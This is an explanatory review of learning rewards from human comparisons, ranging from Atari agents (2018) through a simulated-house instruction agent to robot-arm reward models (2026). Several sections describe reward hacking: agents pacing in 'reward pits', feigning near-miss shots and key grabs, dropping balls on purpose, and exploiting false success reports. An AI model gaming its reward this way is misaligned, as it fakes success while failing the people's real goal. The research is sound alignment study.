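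Agents trained on comparisons alone were also superhuman in Pong and Enduro. They scored 19 in Pong, the same as with demonstrations, and 1,600 in Enduro, which is better than with demonstrations. In the other six games, the agent improved on a poor copy of the tester or roughly matched it, but stayed well below the tester. In five of those six, the algorithm also fell short of the tester when it trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was not the main obstacle. In the sixth, Hero, the agent beat the tester with the true reward but got only halfway to the tester's score with the learned reward.

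The comparison with the true reward is a hard test, because the 6,800 labels covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps.

### Where demonstrations helped and where they held the agent back

Agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, more comparisons didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Across all the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

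A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single run, already made a large difference, and half worked about as well as the full set. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) wondered whether people would do better to spend their time on extra demonstrations instead of labels. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this directly, but their result with half the demonstrations suggests that more of the same kind would have added little.

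In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance. The algorithm never discards them, and the margin rule keeps pulling the agent back towards the tester's mediocre driving even after it has learned to drive better. Another reviewer raised this as a general problem with the method. Ibarz and colleagues had tried to solve it by phasing out the margin rule during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the agent still needed the tester's guidance there. The right setting therefore depends on whether the demonstrator plays better than the agent eventually will, which the user may not know in advance.

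Copying was also fragile. The researchers once accidentally blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own frames. The agent's score fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

### Why comparisons did harm in Private Eye

In Private Eye, the player is a detective who drives around a city looking for suspects and stolen goods. The tester scored between 70,375 and 74,456 in all five runs, so the demonstrations were good and consistent, and an agent that only imitated them was hard to improve on, even with the true reward. Adding comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone.

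The shortage of points probably explains much of this. When neither clip contains any, the annotator's "equal" label trains the reward model to score them alike, even if one shows the detective on the way to a suspect and the other shows him stuck in a side street. An agent trained on such a reward gains little by staying on a good route and may leave it. The automatic labels rank clips from the tester's route above the copy's attempts, whether or not either contains points. With these labels, the agent reached 52,000 points, more than the same algorithm got from the true reward.

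### Four possible sources of error

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent might score badly. The reward model may fit its labels poorly, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. The annotator may make mistakes, or may want something other than a high score. The last two can't occur with synthetic labels, because a program generates them without error from the game's own reward. Runs with synthetic labels therefore show how much the first two problems lower the score.

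To check the fit, the researchers plotted learned rewards against true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With a perfect reward model, all the points would lie on a straight line. With synthetic labels, most games came reasonably close, especially over the longer stretches, so the researchers ruled out poor fit as the general explanation.

The training loss was a less reliable guide to the quality of the learned reward. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times its lowest possible value, yet the learned reward closely followed the game score. Points in Enduro build up continuously with speed, so the program often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because it scored a single point more. The reward model did not capture these differences, but it learned the events that mattered, such as crashes.

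Large differences in reward caused more trouble. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and both comparisons produce the same label. The model can learn the size of the gap only if it also sees clips with scores in between. This contributed to the very low score in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its air runs out. The comparisons did not show how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than a few more hits. The researchers had also replaced the end of each game with a small penalty. The agent could earn more than that penalty by staying under water and shooting, and it never learned to surface.

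### Why human labels failed in Montezuma's Revenge

Human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games, better in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The detailed comparison of human and synthetic reward models uses only one run, but the researchers could trace the difference in these three games to specific causes.

They first measured the effect of mistakes by adding random errors to synthetic labels. The contractors had mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative comparisons are rare and each wrong one therefore matters more.

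The contractors also judged play by standards other than the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked clips down when the explorer died, although dying costs no points. This was sensible, but it taught the agent to be passive, which kept it from fetching the key. In Pong and Breakout, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit.

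The contractors labelled throughout and kept preferring hits, so later labels could not help here, although they would have prevented the endless volleys of 2017.

A reviewer called the reliance on synthetic labels the largest concern about the paper, since a program with access to the score may simply be passing the game's reward on to the agent. The human results partly support this concern, because the synthetic runs show how well the method works with an ideal judge, and in three of the nine games the results with human judges were much worse.

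### Reward pits

In games that are hard to explore, human judges can encourage an agent that is heading the right way before it has scored anything. The contractors tried to shape the reward like this, and their labels show a preference for clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But the result was what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent gets stuck repeating something useless because the reward model scores it highly.

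Suppose a person prefers clips in which the agent walks towards a door, and the reward model learns to give 1 for every step towards the door and 0 for every step away. An agent that walks ten steps to the door gets a total reward of 10, while one that paces back and forth in front of it for 1,000 steps gets 500. The agent therefore gets more reward for pacing, even though the person wanted it to go through the door.

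The problem is older than learned rewards. *Specification Gaming Examples* (DeepMind, 2020), a list of agents that satisfy an objective as written but miss its purpose, includes a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded it for progress towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people who give an agent numerical feedback are commenting on its behaviour, roughly in the sense of "that was good", and that treating these comments as a reward often creates "positive reward cycles". According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their algorithm treats feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do. For example,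 a step towards a door deserves praise while the agent is learning to go there, but not once it always does so.

A comparison between two clips depends less on the agent's current skill than a grade does, but a reward model still turns it into a fixed score. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label in the training data until the end of the run, so a preference for walking towards the door, expressed when the agent could do nothing else, kept raising the reward for walking there long afterwards.

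### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested how useful a reward model is after its training ends. For each game, they froze the reward model from their best run with the full set of labels and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Unlike the frozen model of 2017, these models had learned from a whole run, including skilled play.

A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game. A reward model that no longer changes should make learning easier, so this result suggests that training the agent and the reward model together causes no great difficulty in itself. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its learned reward kept rising while its game score collapsed.

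Captions in *Specification Gaming Examples* describe the agents' behavior in three games. In Hero, where the player shoots spiders and other creatures on the way down a mine, the agent fired shots that seemed certain to hit a spider but just missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moved as if to grab the key but didn't grab it. In Private Eye, it repeatedly seemed about to catch a suspect but didn't.

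All three exploits depend on a reward that comes slightly too early. Because each label applies to a whole clip, the model learned to reward the approach to the key as well as the grab. The original agent nearly always went on to take the key, so the error made no practical difference. The new agent learned to approach the key, stop short and repeat. The reward model's input covers only a quarter of a second of play, so it can't reflect how many times the agent has already done this.

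This also limits what the earlier check on the reward models can show, because Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true rewards only on the play of the agent that trained alongside the model. A model can be accurate about that agent's behaviour and still contain errors that only a different agent's play would reveal.

### Do fresh comparisons prevent reward hacking?

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. They conclude that having a person label new clips throughout training "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games". This is plausible because an agent that finds a high-reward exploit soon spends much of its time on it. The exploit then appears in randomly chosen clips, the person prefers other clips to it, and the reward model learns to stop rewarding it.

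However, new labels correct the learned reward only after the agent has started exploiting its errors. Even with fresh labels, the learned reward sometimes rose while the game score fell, especially when labels contained errors. Contractors labelled new clips only about every six hours, and in that time the agent played about 1.2 million steps. The schedule also reduced labelling during training, from about 50 pairs per 100,000 steps at the start of the main loop to about 5 at the end. A temporary exploit is harmless in an Atari game, but it might do harm in a task with real consequences.

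In a research agenda from the same month, Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model to be accurate even about behaviour the agent has never tried, so that it can steer the agent away from bad ideas in advance. New comparisons can't provide that, because they only cover what the agent has already done. They reprinted one of the plots of collapsing scores and called reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

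Fresh comparisons also work only if the judge recognises the exploit. The runs that avoided lasting reward hacking mostly used a program with access to the true score, which could not count a near miss as a hit. A contractor watching a 1.7-second clip of a shot that barely misses a spider might well count it as one. In the runs with human labels, agents developed lasting failures, getting stuck in reward pits and dropping balls on purpose while contractors were still labelling. Ibarz and colleagues attribute these failures to a difference between the contractors' goals and the game score, and do not count them as reward hacking. Judged by the game score alone, however, they look much like reward hacking, and more labels from the same contractors would have reinforced them.

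Studies of other kinds of agent suggest something similar. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that training on a frozen reward model led to reward hacking unless the model already captured the true reward. Simply updating the model was no remedy in those experiments, because its new data came from a faulty reward signal and it would have learned the fault. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of new comparisons, using another model in place of the true reward. Each round reduced the gap between learned and true reward, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and the gap never closed.

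## An instruction-following agent in a simulated house, 2022

Each Atari game has one goal, which a judge can learn in five minutes. An agent that takes instructions from people gets a new goal every minute or two, and the goals are often vague. For example, someone who asks for a cup to be set down "near" them has no exact distance in mind. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained such an agent in a simulated house. Like the Atari agents of 2018, it first learned by imitating human players and then improved through human judgments. But its judges compared different moments of the same recording instead of two clips.

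### A copy that stopped improving

The house, called the Playhouse, is a 3D environment with a new random arrangement of rooms, furniture and objects in each episode. Two players share it for five minutes. The setter gives instructions and asks questions, and the solver responds by moving around, handling objects and talking. Google DeepMind (2021) had already built a solver that learned mainly by imitating human solvers, and hoped to refine it later with human feedback.

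As in the hardest Atari games, human feedback was only useful after imitation. Without imitation, agents move at random and speak nonsense, according to Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022). But with imitation alone, the agent's success rate on a test task with instructions of the form "put X next to Y" stopped rising after about 700,000 training updates. More than doubling the network's size did not close the gap to the agent that later learned from human judgments. Google DeepMind explains that imitation treats every moment as equally important. For example, an agent can make small errors while walking across a room but not while grasping a cup, and imitation does not make it practise grasping more than walking.

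### Comparing an episode with itself

People have no obvious way to judge in which of two open-ended interactions the solver did better, because the houses, tasks and conversations all differ. In one, the solver might fetch a toy boat slowly but correctly. In the other, it might build a good tower and then give the wrong colour for a chair.

One remedy is to give the agent the same starting situation and the same instruction twice. This works for language models, which can easily write two summaries of one text. With a robot, someone would have to put every object back in its place before the second run. Long interactions also diverge, even from the same start. If the solver asks a question in one run and not in the other, the setter's next sentence will be different.

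The Interactive Agents Team therefore asked people to watch one recording at a time, from the solver's viewpoint, and mark the moments when the solver made progress or went backwards. Raters could scan back and forth and chose which moments to mark. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", the guidelines listed picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as positive events. Picking up a different object, wandering into another room and knocking things over were negative. Raters also marked each of the solver's replies, and a relevant question such as "the white or the red one?" counted as positive.

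A positive mark means the rater prefers the situation just after it to the one just before. The team calls these judgments inter-temporal, borrowing economists' term for choices between different points in time.

Raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had a single rater. Some recordings showed two people playing together and mostly provided examples of good behaviour. In others, when the agent failed, a second person took over its avatar, completed the task and handed back control, so the recording contained both a mistake and its correction. The episodes add up to about 30,000 hours of play. The 2017 contractors spent about five hours judging for an Atari game, so allowing any instruction took far more human time.

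### From marks to rewards

The reward model estimates a utility, U(t), for everything the solver has seen and heard up to step t. Training takes an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂ from the same episode. The loss depends on the marks between them:

- only positive marks: −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))
- only negative marks: −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))
- no marks: C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))²

If there are marks of both kinds, training skips the pair. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, so the first two lines are the usual cross-entropy loss applied to two moments instead of two clips. The third line keeps the utility steady while nothing notable happens, and the constant C sets how strongly.

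The agent's reward at each step is the change in estimated utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t).

Adding up these rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate utilities, so the return is the final utility minus the initial one.

Suppose the setter asks for a tissue roll to go in the bathtub. The solver picks up the roll, which gets a positive mark, and then drops it on the floor, which gets a negative one. If the model estimates the utility at 0 before the pickup, 1.5 while the solver holds the roll and 0.3 after the drop, the agent receives a reward of 1.5 for the pickup and −1.2 for the drop. Comparing two moments on either side of the pickup gives a loss of −ln σ(1.5), or about 0.20. Doing the same for the drop gives −ln σ(1.2), or about 0.26. If the model had kept its estimate at 1.5 after the drop, the second loss would be about 0.69, and training would push the later utility down.

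Training skips any pair of moments with both a positive and a negative mark between them, so it never compares a moment before the pickup with one after the drop. No label therefore determines whether the solver is better off after the drop than at the start. In the example, its estimated utility ends 0.3 higher than it began, although the roll is back on the floor. If the model made this error every time, an agent could gain 0.3 reward per cycle by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll, much like the Atari agents stuck in reward pits. The gain per cycle is small because each drop cancels most of the reward from the pickup. It would be zero if the utility depended only on where things are now, but the model's estimate depends on the whole history.

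Marks also set the zero point of the reward, which comparisons between clips of equal length leave undetermined. A stretch with only positive marks should have a total reward above zero, and an unmarked stretch should have a total close to zero. An agent trained on such a reward gains little by merely prolonging an episode.

The team also tried a more direct approach, using a model's step-by-step predictions of the raters' marks as rewards. These agents outperformed the imitation agent but did significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility. One possible reason is that raters click slightly early or late, which makes the exact step of a click partly random but doesn't affect whether things improved over a longer stretch.

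### Artificial mistakes

The reward model has to judge what it sees against the setter's instruction, because picking up a red fruit can be progress under one instruction and a mistake under another. To teach this, the Interactive Agents Team used a program to create artificial mistakes. With a probability of about a third for each episode, the program replaced either the setter's instruction or the solver's reply with one from a different episode. A recording in which the solver skilfully fetches a boat becomes an example of failure if the instruction is now to count the chairs. Like the automatic labels in the Atari experiments, these examples required no human time.

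The reward model had the same architecture as the agent and started from the imitation agent's weights. In the examples the team shows from recordings outside its training data, its rewards followed the raters' marks well. When the setter asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the solver picked up a yellow fruit and fell as it grabbed a red one. When the team replaced a correct answer to a question with several wrong ones, the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible answers than for incoherent ones.

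### Practising on recorded instructions

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than human setters could supply in person. The team therefore reused recorded episodes, rebuilding the same house and replaying the setter's movements and words step by step while the agent acted freely.

A recorded setter can't react to what the agent does. If the agent asks which ball to fetch, it may earn a reward for a relevant question, but the recording carries on unchanged, so the agent never learns to use an answer. The agent also practises only on instructions that someone has already given. To get around both limits, the team trained a second agent to imitate human setters. Agents that practised with the artificial setter did as well in live tests as agents that practised with recordings, but worse on a set of especially hard instructions.

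Throughout this phase, half of every training batch came from recordings of two people, and on that half the agent still learned to imitate the human solver. A penalty also discouraged changes in when it spoke. Imitation had held the agent back in Enduro, but in the Playhouse it probably did more good than harm. In the main experiment, the reward model was frozen, as in the Atari runs that ended in reward hacking. The reward model had learned from recordings of people and of imitation agents. The imitation loss kept the new agent close to that kind of behaviour, which may be why human ratings rose along with the learned reward.

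### Results with scripts and with people

The new agent succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent at placing one object next to another. It also did better on the other five scripted tasks, which tested skills such as lifting, counting and naming colours. A program checked success on all six tasks but never gave the agent rewards.

The team then collected 162 situations in which people had deliberately given difficult instructions. Each agent continued from each situation ten times, and people rated the results. The agent trained on human judgments again did significantly better than the imitation agent and finished faster.

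In the most realistic test, people played live with the agent for five minutes, gave it 3.5 instructions on average and judged whether it had carried out each one. It succeeded 89% of the time. The paper describes this as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others, which implies a human success rate of 96% or 97%.

The gains were larger for instructions that involved movement than for questions, possibly in part because of the training settings. Imitation was weighted twice as heavily as reinforcement learning for movement and 50 times as heavily for speech, so the agent had less freedom to change what it said than how it moved.

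### Why scripted rewards did badly with people

The Interactive Agents Team also trained agents on the true reward for the six scripted tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but badly on the 162 situations taken from human play. The team's explanation is that the agents could not handle the variety of people's requests. The scripts generated instructions from templates, whereas people asked the agent to build a tower from the white objects in the living room or say whether the bed was larger than the sofa.

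Programmed rules for judging success also miss what people mean. Google DeepMind gives the example of "Put the ball close to the box". The ball is technically closest when it is inside the box, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box. A rule based on distance would reward the wrong behaviour, and refining the rule for this phrase would not help with other instructions. The goal in the Playhouse was to satisfy the person giving the instructions, and the scripted reward was a poor substitute for that, unlike the score in the Atari experiments, which was the actual goal.

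### Two rounds of tower building

The team tested repeated feedback on one type of task, building a tower. People chose which objects to use and where the tower should stand. The team trained the first reward model on 55,000 recorded episodes of the imitation agent, which raters had marked. An agent trained with that reward model then produced another 66,000 episodes with human setters. Raters marked these too, and the team trained a second reward model on both collections.

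According to Google DeepMind, the imitation agent succeeded in 28% of tests, the first-round agent in 57%, the second-round agent in 72% and human players in 61%. The second-round agent did better than human players even though its training still included the imitation loss.

This fits with the Atari finding that a reward model benefits from labels on the agent's latest behaviour. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the second gain came from newer episodes, since the second reward model was also trained on more than twice as many. The 121,000 episodes also took a lot of human effort for one type of instruction.

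### Short-sighted agents

The Interactive Agents Team worried that its method would produce short-sighted agents. Raters tend to mark whether the last few seconds went well, because that is easy to judge, and the loss weights every mark equally. An agent may learn to avoid an action that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal.

Suppose the shelf in the bedroom is full, so the solver has to take down a book before it can put the duck there. The guidelines list picking up anything other than the duck as a negative event. A thoughtful rater might make an exception, but the reward model has learned from thousands of episodes in which picking up the wrong object was a mistake. Suppose the model lowers the utility by 1 when the solver takes the book and raises it by 2 when the duck reaches the shelf 50 steps later. The total is positive, so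 an agent that weighted all rewards equally would move the book.

The actual agent had a discount factor of 0.96, so each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 4%. A reward of 2 that is 50 steps away is worth only 0.26 to the agent when it decides. Taking the book carries a penalty of 1, so leaving it on the shelf looks better. An agent with this setting would not plan far ahead, even with perfect marks, unless the marks also rewarded the steps along the way.

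Asking people about longer stretches is the obvious remedy, but the team points out that it makes feedback scarce. A rater who judges a five-minute episode as a whole supplies one label instead of 14. It is hard to tell from the team's tests how serious the problem is, because people gave an instruction about every minute and a half.

### Selecting one behaviour from several

Imitation can also produce an agent that is competent but does the wrong thing, because the people it copied had different goals. Jelley, Cao and colleagues studied this in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), using Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox. At the start of a match, players cross a small island to one of three jump pads, which throw them onto different parts of the main map. The researchers wanted an agent that always took a particular pad.

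The researchers first trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play. It reached a pad in 56% of runs, most often the middle one. They then trained it to imitate 300 good runs, 100 for each pad, which raised the rate to 89% and spread the runs more evenly across the pads. The agent could now usually reach a pad, but it had not learned which one to choose.

The agent learned which pad to choose from comparisons between runs. A program ranked runs that reached the desired pad first, runs that reached another pad second, and runs that reached none last, and it preferred faster runs within each group. All runs began in the same small area with the same purpose, which avoided the difficulty of comparing unlike episodes. The reward model gave each whole run a single score. A run lasted about ten seconds if the agent took a direct route.

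With about 100 comparisons, the reward model ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could provide that many in under an hour. The low number depended on reusing what the agent had learned by imitation. At every number of comparisons, reward models that processed the images with the agent's own network did better than models that used random features of the images. But the labels were synthetic and contained no mistakes, and choosing between three pads is much simpler than judging a style of play.

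After about a day of practice, the agent reliably took the left pad. The same procedure reached only about 40% success on the right pad. The two tasks look equally hard, but the agent had almost never gone to the right pad from the starting points on the right. Only 1% of its successful runs to that pad began there, so the reward model had little of this behaviour to reinforce.

The researchers fixed this by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of its own runs that the reward model scored highest, and then continuing with reinforcement learning. In a workshop version of the paper, Jelley and colleagues write that each stage of training makes an agent more specialised and less varied, which speeds up learning but can leave the agent brittle. The 300 carefully chosen runs had made the agent better at reaching pads but, from some starting points, harder to redirect.

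### Later agents in virtual worlds

*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) changes how an imitation agent behaves in Minecraft without altering its network. The agent receives its goal as a list of numbers. The method collects a hundred or so runs, labels the better and worse ones, and adjusts the goal so that the agent is more likely to act as it did in the better runs. It needs no separate reward model. Over 17 tasks, two agents improved by an average of 72.0% and 81.6% relative to their starting performance. These averages give a lot of weight to tasks that began near zero, since one rise in success from 1.2% to 7.4% counts as an improvement of more than 500%.

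Game rewards supplied most of the labels. Like the work on jump pads, the method needs an imitation agent that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is no better run to learn from. On unfamiliar maps and starting positions, adjusting the goal worked 13.4% better than retraining the whole network, which tended to memorise details of the training maps. In simulated robot manipulation, *FDPP* (2025) also used comparisons to change which behaviour an imitation policy shows, using 1,024 pairs of single states for each reward model.

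*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the most direct successor to the Playhouse agent. The team built this agent, also called SIMA 2, from Google's Gemini model and trained it in the Playhouse, two other research environments and seven commercial games. It first imitated human players and then practised tasks that a program could check. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, on both program-judged and human-judged tasks. Training with program-checked rewards had left the agents of 2022 helpless with human instructions, but SIMA 2 could still follow them. Gemini's knowledge of language probably helped, as did a much wider range of tasks, many of them suggested by people exploring the games.

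For a new game without such checks, the team used Gemini as the judge. They gave it a video of each whole attempt, and it scored the attempt from 0 to 100 based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers wrote the scoring instructions so that the results agreed with human comparisons on a small set of attempts, and Gemini did the judging from then on. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) also remove the human judge in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*. They measure how far a robot's attempt progresses along a few expert demonstrations and turn the results into preference labels.

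In ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on, SIMA 2 initially scored above 50, the threshold for success, on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. The same model had provided both these scores and the training reward, so the scores could also have risen because the agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test, in which the researchers trained an agent on tasks that Gemini invented, then guided it through the game by hand. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

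Scoring whole attempts avoids the bias towards local progress that worried the 2022 team, at least for tasks short enough to judge from one video. But the SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks that take many steps of reasoning, and that it keeps only a short part of its interactions in memory because it has to respond quickly.

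## Robot arms trained with a reward model built on comparisons, 2026

Each reward model described so far was built for one game or one virtual house. A robotics laboratory working this way would need new comparisons for every task, and perhaps for every arm and camera position. Many researchers therefore train general reward models, which score a robot's attempt from a video and the instruction, even on tasks that were not in their training data. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods that use large pretrained models to evaluate robots.

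In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added comparisons between whole attempts to such a model. Robometer starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and is trained on just over a million videos of 21 kinds of robot and some people doing household tasks.

### Why failures are hard to label

Earlier general reward models learned mainly from progress labels. A person steers a robot through a task, and a program numbers the frames of the recording in even steps up to 1. In an eight-frame video, the second frame gets 0.25 and the sixth gets 0.75. These labels take almost no effort to produce, and they are roughly right because a competent operator keeps moving towards the goal.

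This rule doesn't work for failures. Suppose a robot is supposed to put a marker in a pen holder but drops it after carrying it most of the way. The last frame should not get a 1, but it is unclear whether it should get 0.5, 0.2 or 0. Someone would have to score the video frame by frame, so developers have mostly left failures out of the training data. A reward model trained only on successes can then do well by giving later frames higher scores, whatever happens in them.

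If one attempt at a task succeeded and another failed, a program can record the first as better without a number for how far the second one got.

### The three-part loss

Robometer receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Its loss is the sum of three parts with equal weight:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

- L_prog trains the model to estimate progress in each frame of the first video. The model spreads its probability over ten levels between 0 and 1, and the average of these levels is its estimate.
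- L_succ trains it to estimate, for each frame, the probability that the robot has completed the task.
- L_pref trains it to predict which video shows the better attempt, using the same cross-entropy loss as the 2017 method.

Robometer takes both videos as input and predicts the probability of the choice directly, instead of scoring each video separately and computing the probability with the Bradley-Terry model. When Liang and colleagues used Bradley-Terry instead, the learned reward ranked attempts much less accurately.

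The robot's reward comes from the progress and success estimates, not directly from the predicted preference. Comparisons still help because all three outputs share one network. To predict which attempt is better, the network has to detect events such as a dropped marker, and the progress estimate can use the same information. In the 2017 method, by contrast, the reward was whatever function best explained people's choices.

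### Three sources of pairs

A program builds the pairs during training in three ways:

1. **Better against worse attempts.** Two videos show the same task, and the program prefers the success to the failure, or the attempt with the higher completion score.
2. **Wrong instruction.** Two videos show different tasks. The program picks one of their instructions and prefers the video that matches it. The other video gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
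3. **Rewound video.** The program takes part of a successful video and makes a second version that runs backwards, either completely or from some point on. In the second version, a cup that the robot has just lifted goes back down to the table. The program prefers the forward version and gives the reversed frames falling progress labels.

The 2022 raters in the Playhouse also judged progress within one recording, but they marked events that had happened, whereas the setback in a rewound video is generated by a program.

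About 140,000 of the training videos, or 13%, come from collections that contain both successes and failures. Nearly three quarters of those videos are simulations. The researchers produced some failures by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations.

### Preferences that nobody expressed

People did not directly compare most of these pairs. Liang and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because the comparisons need no further human annotation. Human judgment enters indirectly, through operators who decided what counted as a finished demonstration and through evaluators in RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies at several sites, who scored how much of a task each attempt completed. RoboArena supplied 12,379 videos, about 1% of the total. In another collection, a vision-language model had been used to label attempts as successes or failures, and the researchers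 used a second model to remove the 45% that seemed mislabelled or unsuitable.

Robometer's reward therefore reflects only a narrow human preference, that a robot should do the task it was given and finish it. None of the three rules ranks one clean success above another, so the pairs contain almost no information about whether people prefer a gentle robot or a fast one.

In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three other robot reward models with RoboArena's human evaluators. The models matched the evaluators' judgments on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects, but on 52% to 62% when it involved tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. In one of the paper's own recordings, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave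 the attempt high rewards.

Tian and colleagues did not test Robometer, but they tested one model trained on artificially altered successes and another trained on automatic progress labels, both of which are also central to Robometer's training. The third model they tested was a general vision-language model that takes examples in its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference to its accuracy, but adding videos of real failures raised it by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for those videos raised it by about 10% on the hardest tasks. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) follows this advice by training reward models on a varied collection of robot failures.

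### What comparisons added in unseen scenes

To measure what the comparisons contributed, Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer without some of its parts. They tested them on recordings from six scenes at three universities, none of which had appeared in training. The main measure was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of pairs a model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

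| Training | Rank correlation | Gap between success and failure | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

If there are no ties, a rank correlation of 0.31 means that the model orders about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. Most of the gain came before training included any failed attempts, from comparisons that needed only successful videos. When the researchers removed one source of pairs at a time from the full model, removing rewound videos lowered the correlation the most, to 0.48. Invented failures were therefore surprisingly good substitutes for real ones, at least for distinguishing broad levels of success.

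The last column shows how closely the reward rises with time in successful videos, a common test of robot reward models. All three versions look equally good by this test. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that any score that simply rises with time would pass it.

### Training a real arm

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to improve π0, a policy trained by imitation to control a robot arm. π0 produces each movement by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step, and different starting numbers lead to different movements. The researchers left π0 unchanged and trained a small second policy to choose the starting numbers. Like the Xbox agent that learned which jump pad to take, the robot mostly learned to choose good movements from those it could already make.

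In the first task, the arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. At each step, the reward was Robometer's progress estimate minus 1. Once the success estimate rose above 0.6, the run ended and the robot received the progress estimate with nothing subtracted.

This formula protects against the reward pits of 2018. Suppose the arm holds the bowl just above the table and Robometer estimates its progress at 0.9. If the progress estimate were the reward, hovering there for 100 steps would earn 90 points. With 1 subtracted at each step, hovering loses 10 points, and the robot can only gain by finishing. But the formula relies heavily on the success estimate, because a false report of success ends the run with a positive reward.

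After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes on the robot, the success rate rose from 20% to 85%. In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer also determined when the arm moved on to the second stage. The success rate on this task rose from 20% to 70%.

These figures come from 20 trials each, so 85% means 17 successes and 20% means 4. Chance is very unlikely to explain gains that large, though the exact rates are uncertain. Repeated trials of one trained policy also don't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

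### Top scores for the wrong object

The same experiment with a rival reward model, RoboReward, reached 55% on the bowl task and stayed at 20% on the two-stage task. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) had trained the model to score video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. In the robot runs, a 5 counted as success.

RoboReward often gave a 5 when the arm picked up something other than the bowl. During training on this task, it reported success 51 times, and 45 of those reports were false. Each false report rewarded the robot for the wrong action and ended the run before it could do the right one. Robometer reported success 18 times, all correctly. In the two-stage task, π0 often dropped the corn beside the pot. RoboReward tended to count this as success and switch to the lid stage, and the trained robot kept dropping corn into various parts of the dish rack.

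Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues had few videos of failed attempts for training RoboReward, so they paired successful videos with instructions the robot had not followed, and cut other videos short to imitate partial progress. They designed the model to score finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues used it throughout each run, where one mistaken score of 5 could end the run. In a test of 27 evaluators, Liang, Lin and colleagues found that RoboReward was good at sorting completed attempts but the worst at noticing when a robot undid its progress.

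In experiments by RoboReward's developers on a real robot, the larger version of RoboReward trained better policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, but worse ones than rewards given by people. General models have since improved. On RoboReward's own test, *FLORA* (2026) reports an average error of 0.67 points for RoboReward, 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.40 for FLORA's new reward model.

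### Robometer makes the same mistake with drawers

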